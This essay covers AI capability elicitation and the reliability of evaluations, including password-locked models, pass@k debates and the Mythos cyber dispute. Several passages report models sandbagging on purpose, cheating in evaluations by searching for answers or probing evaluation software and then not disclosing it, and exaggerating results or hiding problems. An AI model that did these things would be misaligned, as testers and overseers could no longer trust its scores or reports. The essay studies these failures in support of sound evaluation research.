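Oh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in most of their 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, tested on tasks that require tools. The post-trained models usually did better on one try, but the base models tended to overtake them as the number of tries grew. In a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B completed over 85 percent of tasks at least once in 128 tries, compared with 56 percent for the post-trained version. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model completed every time from zero to 26 percent, but also raised the share that it never completed from 12 to 44 percent. Oh and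 colleagues switched off the post-trained models' reasoning mode, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

### Does a large overhang remain?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published the far better AIME results for the same base model the following month. The base model clearly had a large post-training overhang, at least in mathematics. In 2025 some writers on AI safety argued that current models still have a large one. They pointed out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. They also argued that companies now hurry to build the next model before they have explored the current one, and that a few more years of work on prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds should reveal much more. If they are right, a model could pass a safety limit long before any test showed it.

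Others replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of the easily reached ability on the kinds of tasks they train for. Some also said that current models often fail because they reason poorly, for example about a hard bug in unfamiliar code, and that a better prompt or scaffold would not help much. They asked for examples of useful tasks that existing models could do at a reasonable cost with better elicitation. Supporters of the overhang argument answered that nobody in 2022 could have listed the techniques of 2025 either.

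The critics were less confident about tasks without an easy and reliable check, such as running a business for a month. For these they suggested a rough upper limit. If a model can complete programming tasks that take a person four hours, evaluators could cautiously assume that better training would let it handle four hours' worth of messier office work. This assumes that training has already brought programming close to the model's limit, and Composer 2.5 is evidence against that. It is also unclear how to match a programming task with an equally difficult task of another kind.

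Evidence from 2026 supports the critics' distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei explains the difference with the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) expected that by the end of 2026 AI models would manage some software projects that would take a person years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas.

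By contrast, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April 2026, describes models that exaggerate their results, hide problems and stop before finishing. It finds these faults mostly on tasks that are larger or that a program cannot easily check. A model that stops early may be able to do more than it delivers, so some overhang could remain. But the same behaviour could also hide an inability to do the rest of the work.

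The line between the two kinds of task can move. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests were slow, but about a year later Cursor could run hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at once for its training. The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that people use "hard to verify" for several different problems. A commenter on the essay expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other hard-to-verify tasks.

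A task can also look uncheckable only because today's models are bad at it, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests. It gives the example of original research, which models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable often do poorly even though they are excellent at engineering. If developers find a way to reward good research, existing models could improve at it quickly, as they did at mathematics. Nobody has yet shown how large that improvement would be.

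## Was the ability in the model before it was brought out?

Steam at Kern River raised the recovery factor without adding any oil to the rock. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised a base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It may likewise have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have added one the model lacked. The two scores are not enough to tell which. Some researchers have therefore hidden abilities in models, so that they know the abilities are there, and then tested which methods bring them out.

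### Abilities that researchers hid

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming, they worked as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to write good code.
2. They collected poor answers from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model.
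3. They trained the DeepSeek model to give good answers when it saw the password and to imitate Pythia's answers when it did not.
4. They tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

They did the same with mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and explanations of bugs in code. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One answer could hardly have taught the model to program, so the ability must have survived the locking. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a whole solution.

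Training on one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Locked models trained on lower-quality answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama itself but often stayed well below their hidden level, however many examples they got.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without any good examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did much worse in mathematics, because Pythia is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. When the locked model's visible behaviour was random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

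Other researchers have built password locks that are harder to remove. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one called circuit breaking, which trains both the model's answers and its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that prompting could still recover such a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover its ability to write code. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the model could not program.

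### Why natural abilities may be harder to recover

A password lock is simple, since the model only has to check whether a particular string is present. An ability that nobody hid on purpose may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do the tasks well before locking them, so the good answers were probably easier to bring out than they would be in an ordinary model. And their locked models still made weak attempts at each task, which reinforcement learning could improve.

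They tested part of this concern with very small models that applied a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned all the functions before fine-tuning added the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though still not very much.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports successful recoveries but similarly warns that a model that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning about its situation may be harder to unlock than one with a password. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The planted abilities therefore show that fine-tuning can expose an ability that prompts miss, but not how many such abilities ordinary models have. A failed attempt at recovery is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

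### How little training is enough?

Nobody knows beforehand which abilities are hidden in an ordinary model, so researchers have looked at how much training an improvement takes. If a tiny change to the model produces a large improvement, most of the ability was probably there already.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports an extreme case, in which researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights in a pre-trained model. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap in score between the pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. Even at 32 bits per weight, 100 weights hold only 400 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. That is far too little to contain a course in mathematics, but it could be enough to direct the model to something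 it had already learned.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) did without ordinary training. They made thousands of copies of a model, added small random numbers to the weights of each, and tested each one on practice problems. They kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new problems by vote. With models of up to 8 billion weights, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods given the same training compute.

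The practice problems could influence the result only by determining which copies were chosen. There are about 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 50 copies from 5,000, so the choice can carry at most about 400 bits of information. Almost everything else the chosen copies could do must have come from the original model or from luck.

But Gan and Isola found that some of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. Voting also takes 50 times as much computation per answer, and some of the methods they compared it with made only one attempt per question. The copies that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others. Larger models had more useful neighbours than small ones. In a toy experiment with simple curves, a network with no pre-training had none, which suggests that they come from pre-training.

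Another approach is to withhold the correct answers. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes fine-tuning a model on its own answers after making them logically consistent with one another. With about 2,000 examples, this produced 91 to 99 percent of the improvement from training on correct answers. Since the model wasn't given the right answers, it must already have been able to work most of them out. With about 30,000 examples, however, training on correct answers worked better. The first couple of thousand correct answers may therefore mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while a larger set also adds new ones.

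*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses small amounts of training to test for hidden behaviours. Earlier researchers had found rare prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run a program, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the weights in an adapter on examples of each behaviour. This produced 64 percent of the effect of training the whole adapter for the false claims, but had no effect for the other two behaviours.

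The test depends on training the right number of weights. Training too few teaches the model nothing, while training all of them teaches it both the new behaviours and the hidden one. Kane and colleagues studied things the models could certainly do but rarely did, such as recommending drugs. That takes no skill, so the test may not work as well for telling a latent ability from an absent one.

### Measuring what a model learns, in bits

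The number of weights is a crude measure, because a weight can store a lot of information or almost none. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes measuring the information itself. It treats a model's predictions as a code in which more likely answers take fewer bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, encoding that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and 0 bits if the model is certain of the answer.

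Researchers train the model on *n* examples. They record its loss on each correct answer just before training it on that answer, and add up the losses. After training, they measure its average loss on the correct answers to new examples.

excess description length = total cost of the *n* answers during training − *n* × average cost per new answer after training

The second part is the number of bits needed to encode the answers if the model had been fully trained from the beginning. The difference is the useful information the model took from the examples.

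Suppose a choir treasurer trains two models to mark expense claims 1 or 0, depending on whether the choir's rules allow them, using the same 400 marked claims. The first model can already apply the rules but has no information about whether 1 means "allowed" or "refused". The second cannot apply the rules at all. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit. The first model can work out which number means what from the first example, and its average loss is 0.1 bits from then on. The second model improves slowly and also ends at 0.1 bits.

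| Claims | Cost for the first model, bits | Cost for the second model, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10.9 | 90 |
| 101 to 200 | 10 | 60 |
| 201 to 300 | 10 | 30 |
| 301 to 400 | 10 | 20 |
| Total during training | 40.9 | 200 |
| 400 claims at the final 0.1 bits | 40 | 40 |
| Excess description length | 0.9 | 160 |

The two models started and finished with the same performance, but the second absorbed almost 180 times as much information. Training mostly elicited an ability from the first model and taught one to the second. If the treasurer had marked the claims at random, either model might have memorised the marks, but it would have done no better on new claims, and its excess description length would have been close to zero.

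More data also affects the two kinds of learning differently. The information gained per example falls from the start when training elicits an ability, because later examples add little, but it may rise at first when training teaches one. If the second model had stopped after 100 claims with an average loss of 0.8 bits, it would have gained 90 − 80 = 10 bits, or 0.1 per claim, compared with 0.4 per claim over all 400. The gain per example can rise like this when a task has several parts and the model needs examples of them all. If the choir had ten rules and each claim illustrated one of them at random, it would take about 29 claims on average to cover every rule.

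*Bits That Count*, a follow-up, reports that real models behave this way on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. The most convincing evidence is an experiment previewed in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, in which researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then trained it on a task that used the skill. The earlier training cut the information the task required by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one seen in teaching to the one seen in eliciting.

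The measure still has important limits. It changes with the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. Learning to use the right format can look like a burst of learning at the start, which matters for base models because they often fail by using the wrong format. The theory so far covers only training on worked examples, so it cannot yet be applied to DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The measure is also a sliding scale, where 1 bit suggests eliciting and a million bits suggests teaching, but many real cases will fall in between.

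### Do base models already solve the same problems?

Most of the argument over reinforcement learning has been about repeated tries. If a base model can solve a problem in one of 256 tries, training that makes it succeed every time may only have made a rare success common. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise a model's score with one try and lower it with many.

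| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance of success per try | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance of success per try | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average score with one try (pass@1) | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 tries (pass@256) | 96% | 51% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But with 256 tries, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model nearly always fails on B.

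Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the one-try success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but reduced the share that the model could solve within 256 tries.

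Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model solved almost no 2024 AIME problems that the base model could not solve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing kinds of reasoning more likely without creating new ones. Oh and colleagues later found the same reversal in most of their tests with tools.

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model however many tries both had, and Yue and colleagues concluded that it had learned new ways of reasoning. But knowing the kind of training is also not enough to tell whether an ability was already in the model. Just 29 such solutions gave a larger Qwen model much of the benefit of reasoning training, which looks much more like eliciting an existing ability.

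### Could the base models just be guessing?

With enough tries, a model can get a right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at one problem would include the right answer 64 percent of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, a model that had not been through the paper's reinforcement learning solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries. One hundred random guesses among 30 answers would include the right one 97 percent of the time.

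Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. They compared a Qwen model before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems unlike those in the training. The table shows the average over five tasks for the original model and for versions trained with GRPO, which DeepSeek used, and KL-Cov, which encourages the model to keep trying varied answers.

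| | Average success with one try | Problems solved in at least 20% of tries | Problems solved in at least 80% of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

By this measure, training clearly expanded what the model could do reliably. But the measure doesn't test the same thing as pass@*k*. A model that solves a hard problem by sound reasoning in 5 percent of its tries has some of the ability, which a 20 percent threshold would miss.

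Yue and colleagues expected the objection about guessing and read some of the solutions themselves. They took 25 school word problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of its tries, and found at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of them. On the AIME, they found one for 5 out of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case. The base models also caught up on programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a whole set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing inflates the base models' scores on some tests, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

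### How often does training lose ground?

Other critics argued that the training in these experiments was too short. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues held that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested Liu and colleagues' model, ProRL, and many others to see whether the reported reversals were larger than chance would produce.

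Yang examined nine trained models at the usual limits on response length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one narrowly met his standard for a real reversal, and it no longer met it after he corrected for the number of comparisons. But the tests often had low statistical power. For ProRL, 1,000 problems with 256 tries each gave only about a one in five chance of detecting a loss of the size he estimated.

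The length limit also changed the results. Base models tend to write longer, less orderly solutions, so they hit the limit more often. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit it in 31 percent of its tries, compared with 12 percent for its trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no reversal at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically clear one at 32,000.

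Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems, a 32,000-token limit and 128 tries per problem. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model. One of them, ProRL, led by 11.4 points with one try but trailed by 2.1 points with 128, despite its longer training. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss, which suggests that a loss is not inevitable.

The losses came from a small group of problems. The base model for ProRL solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training improved results on the hard problems, but for 2 or 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. In most of those cases, it still failed when Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution.

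*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation. The training may reinforce a wrong approach before a rare correct one has appeared. For example, if a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its tries, there is an 85 percent chance that all 16 answers DeepSeek's method samples will be wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems may push it further towards the wrong approach.

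*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome the lack of correct answers and help a model solve problems that its base model could not.

Yang's last experiment allowed up to 4,096 tries on 3,000 new problems. Four versions of a small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 200 tries and stayed behind. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. This supports Yue and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of training, at least for small models.

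### New combinations of old skills

A model might also learn to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on problems made by joining two mathematics problems into one. The researchers then tested models on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion weights trained this way got 69 percent right, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 14 billion got 80 percent instead of 70. These figures are averages over eight tries, so they do not show whether the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could have solved the same chains with hundreds of tries.

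*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar result for a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with new shapes.

A model may still need some examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it new combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned a model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five short calculations. The model learned to solve these chains if the worked examples included chains of two, but otherwise made no progress, even though it could do each calculation separately. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without such examples, so whether they are necessary is still in dispute.

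Someone who can add and multiply but has never worked out a compound interest payment has all the skills the calculation requires and may need only a hint. Whether the hint elicits the ability or teaches it depends partly on how long the person would have taken to find the method alone.

### How much help is allowed?

Under Greenblatt and colleagues' working definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability, makes it perform well. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt. This definition makes it very hard to show that an ability is absent, because a better prompt might always exist.

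The line between helping a model use an ability and supplying that ability is much less clear for other methods. If a base model solves a problem in 1 percent of its tries, a user who wants one answer will nearly always get a wrong one. With 256 tries and a program that checks the answers, the user will get a correct solution 92 percent of the time. The checker helps by picking out the right answer, but it does not write the solution. With enough tries, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random strings of tokens would include a correct proof, and nobody would say that a random number generator can do mathematics. They considered 128 or 1,024 tries realistic, but any such limit is a choice about how much computation to allow.

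"In the model" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone states the prompt, the tools, the number of tries and the amount of training allowed. Recovery factors also depend on the method, but geologists can estimate the in-place volume separately, and nobody has an equivalent estimate for models. The right limits depend on who will have access to the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers abilities that someone could reach with prompts alone and, as they note, leaves out those that light fine-tuning would bring out. That may be the right boundary for a model that people can use only through a chat window. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train 100 of those weights, and the abilities this brings out should count as the model's.

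## Do published evaluations understate or overstate what models can do?

A published score is too low if the testers used a poor setup, and too high if the model got the answers without solving the problems. A correct score can still mislead readers who apply it to a different model or a different kind of task.

### Studies of older and weaker models

Academic studies often test models that are well behind the best ones available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers, nearly all from 2022 to April 2026, that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150 points. A paper's gap is the score of the best model available at the time of the test minus the score of the best model tested.

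Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, slightly less than the 10.85 in the first version of the audit. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

The nine-month figure depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18 percent of those included test dates. For every paper without a date, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give very different results.

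| Assumed delay where a paper gives no test date | Median gap, points | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 13 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 9 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3 |
| Only the 746 scored papers that give a date | 3.52 | 3 |

The papers that give a date may not be typical, since 28 percent of medical papers gave one but only 5 percent of coding papers did.

Converting points to months can also mislead, because many researchers chose a cheaper model rather than an older one. In about a tenth of the papers, the gap was exactly 12.63 points, the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the index came out three months after GPT-4. Cost is one likely reason for such choices, since a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

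These papers may measure their models correctly. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a made-up but typical 2026 paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on written medical cases without reasoning or tools. Its abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis. Even if the score is accurate, it is poor evidence about the best models of 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Papers with negative conclusions did not have significantly larger gaps than papers with positive ones, so the problem is not limited to reports of failure.

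Testing a weak model is like judging a whole oil region by one small field, while under-eliciting a given model is like judging a field by what poor pumps can bring up. The audit mostly measures the use of weak models. It also shows that papers leave out a lot about their setups. Of 524 full texts on models that can reason, only 21 percent stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. But a team may have used a good setup without describing it.

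Gringras and Salahshoor also tried to illustrate the combined effect of a weak model and a poor setup on SWE-bench Verified. In their illustration, nine changes cut the score from 80.8 to 9.9 percent. Six of these steps are estimates, and the three taken from measured results all involve a switch to an older model, so the illustration cannot show how much of the drop comes from poor elicitation.

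### Scores meant as minimums

Even testers who work hard on elicitation expect to miss some of what a model can do. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR treats the figures in its main paper on time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can improve performance greatly. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. The results for the other models may therefore fall further short of what they can do, and some of the apparent difference between two models may come from how much effort the testers put into each.

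A test can also be too easy to show everything a strong model can do. METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It added that warning in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Small budgets can also lower scores, and a model might deliberately underperform.

Even a lower bound for these tasks can overstate what models can do in other work. The people METR hires to time its tasks know much less about them than someone who does similar work every day. If a task takes them four hours but would take an experienced worker two, a four-hour horizon corresponds to only two hours of that worker's time. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying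 on automatic checks.

### Cheating and leaked questions

Cheating can make a score too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and examines the cybersecurity ones in detail. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. It had another model read the record of each run and flag attempts to cheat. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the web for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

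An attempt to cheat does not always raise the score. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, no model has cheated undetected in any result they have published. They could not rely on asking the models about cheating, because the models often did not disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating can spoil an evaluation even when testers notice it. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

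Correcting for cheating can make a score too low. If testers mark a run as a failure because the model looked up the answer, they don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly.

Some training may make cheating more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 percent of the time. The rate was 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only one family of models. If testers do not look for cheating, they may mistake some of it for ability gained from training.

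A model's training data may also include questions from the test. Suppose it includes a fifth of them, with their answers, and the model has memorized them all. If the model can solve half of the remaining questions, it will score 60 percent instead of 50.

Researchers can cause such leaks. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit in which Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 studies that used ChatGPT and counted about 4.7 million test samples that the models had been exposed to in a single year. If a developer trains later models on the conversations from these studies, those models may reproduce the answers from memory. The count doesn't measure how much this exposure raised any score.

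The GAIA questions used in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* have public answers, and Starace did not run his planned check on a separate set of questions with secret answers. Leaked answers would probably affect the scores more than the comparison of scaffolds, because each model had the same knowledge in all three scaffolds.

Faults in the test materials can have a similar effect. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tested whether models could break cryptographic schemes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 9 of 49 tasks. Just over half of those successes were genuine, and the rest depended on quirks in the schemes' reference code. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on 42 tasks, about four-fifths of them genuinely. The raw scores therefore overstated what both models could do, by a larger proportion for Sonnet 4.5.

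### Credit for the scaffold's work

A score can be accurate for a whole system but overstate what the model can do alone. Suppose the choir treasurer gives the model a program that finds every duplicate expense claim. The model only has to run the program to find them all, but it might miss most of them without it. If the treasurer reports the result as the model's own skill, someone who uses the model without the program will expect too much of it.

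People can also supply skills that a model lacks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results in cybersecurity may depend more on how well people direct the models and check their work than on what the models do alone. This makes it harder to tell how much a new model contributed to a result.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

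In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and some argued that existing models could already do much of the same.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and considers finding and exploiting flaws separately. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen tests into a cybersecurity index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later, was 3 months ahead.

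AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.7 and 38.1.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people found GPT-5.5 just as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Many of the tests were also so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

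Epoch AI took many of the index's scores from developers' own reports, so differences in setup may account for part of the lead.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations could search far more than before. An oil company that drills three times as many wells will probably find more oil even if its drills are no better.

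The maintainers of curl, a widely checked code library, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. However, those tools may have left little to find, so the result can't show how Mythos Preview would compare with them on software with more flaws. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the company AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

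Two experiments tested whether other models could repeat some of the finds. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models three tries at finding each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. They gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which made the task considerably easier. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 tries, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none.

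This suggests that the flaws were hard to find, but earlier models might still have found them with better support. The experiment left out the best models available just before Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is newer than Mythos Preview, Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, and the identifier that David and Gervais list for Claude Opus 4.7 belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The experiment also limited each stage of a run to 15 minutes and 250,000 input tokens, while Anthropic had described a larger search with many copies of the model and repeated attempts. David and Gervais did not run Mythos Preview under their own conditions, so they had no score for it to compare with the others.

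The result in *Code-Augur* (2026) suggests the opposite. In a scaffold made for finding flaws, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro found, for $1.39, one that Mythos had reported first. A single success doesn't show how often another model can do this, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is newer than Mythos Preview.

A reliable test would give Mythos Preview and the best earlier model the same software, scaffold and budget, and count the confirmed flaws each finds. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that outside researchers had access only to public models, so they could not run such a test. Epoch AI concludes that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. It thinks the practical advantage probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The improvement in exploiting flaws is well supported, but extra spending may explain much of the rise in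 the number of flaws found.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Early estimates of reserves in American oil fields tended to be too low, partly because the reporting rules were cautious. AI evaluations have no such rules, so whether a score is likely to understate or overstate what a model can do depends on who ran the test and what the reader wants to know.

Careful outside testers probably understate what a model can do on well-defined tasks. They can often catch cheating by reading the transcripts, but they have no similar way to find out how much a better setup would add. The shortfall may be small for common programming tasks, where METR's simple scaffold did about as well as Claude Code. It is probably larger when testers have less experience with the tasks or set a small budget.

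Developers' scores on public tests could understate or overstate what their models can do. Developers know their models well and can afford large budgets, which makes under-elicitation less likely. But some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, and high scores help to sell the product. Several OPEC members similarly stood to gain from declaring high oil reserves in the 1980s.

Published scores probably overstate how well models do everyday work, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. Academic papers tend to understate what the best available AI can do because of which models researchers chose to test, and Gringras and Salahshoor found that this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The two errors do not cancel out, because they concern different things.

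The sizes of these effects are also hard to compare. Changing the setup has moved some models' scores by 20 or 30 points, but much of the evidence on cheating and leaks consists of counts of attempts and exposed questions, which cannot be converted into points. Geologists could see whether their early estimates tended to be too low or too high by counting how many later rose. To make a similar count for AI, testers would have to retest a fixed group of old models with newer methods, on questions the models could not have seen.

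## Can gains on an existing model be forecast?

A growth function for oil fields predicts how much an estimate will rise as a field gets older. A similar curve for AI models would predict how much a released model's scores will rise as people find better ways to use it. To build one, forecasters would need scores for the same weights on the same test at several dates, and a measure of how much effort people had put into the model by each date. Oil companies in the United States have had to report production and proved reserves for each field every year since 1977, but AI developers have no similar reporting requirement.

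### Keeping the model and the test the same

Testers can keep a copy of an open model, but they can test a closed one only while its developer still offers it. The developer may also update the model without changing its name.

Retesting is expensive too. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a leaderboard for AI agents that play games. After the leaderboard's scaffold changed, researchers retested eight models over 34,725 games. Other games on the leaderboard cost $8 to $13 each on average, so the retest probably cost between $270,000 and $450,000.

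Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Vals AI has closed its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard to new models because the best ones already score up to 97 percent.

An old model's score can even rise because other people have improved the software it uses. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tested two unchanged models with older and newer releases of ordinary programs. In all 12 combinations of model and program, the model did better with the newest release than with the oldest. With QGIS, a mapping program, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41 to 69 percent and Claude Haiku's from 33 to 65 percent. The programmers had improved the software for human users.

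Better written instructions can have the same effect. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), four coding agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average when given a newer version of a project's instruction files rather than an older one. The gain was almost as large on tasks where every file and command named in the old instructions still existed, so outdated details explain little of it.

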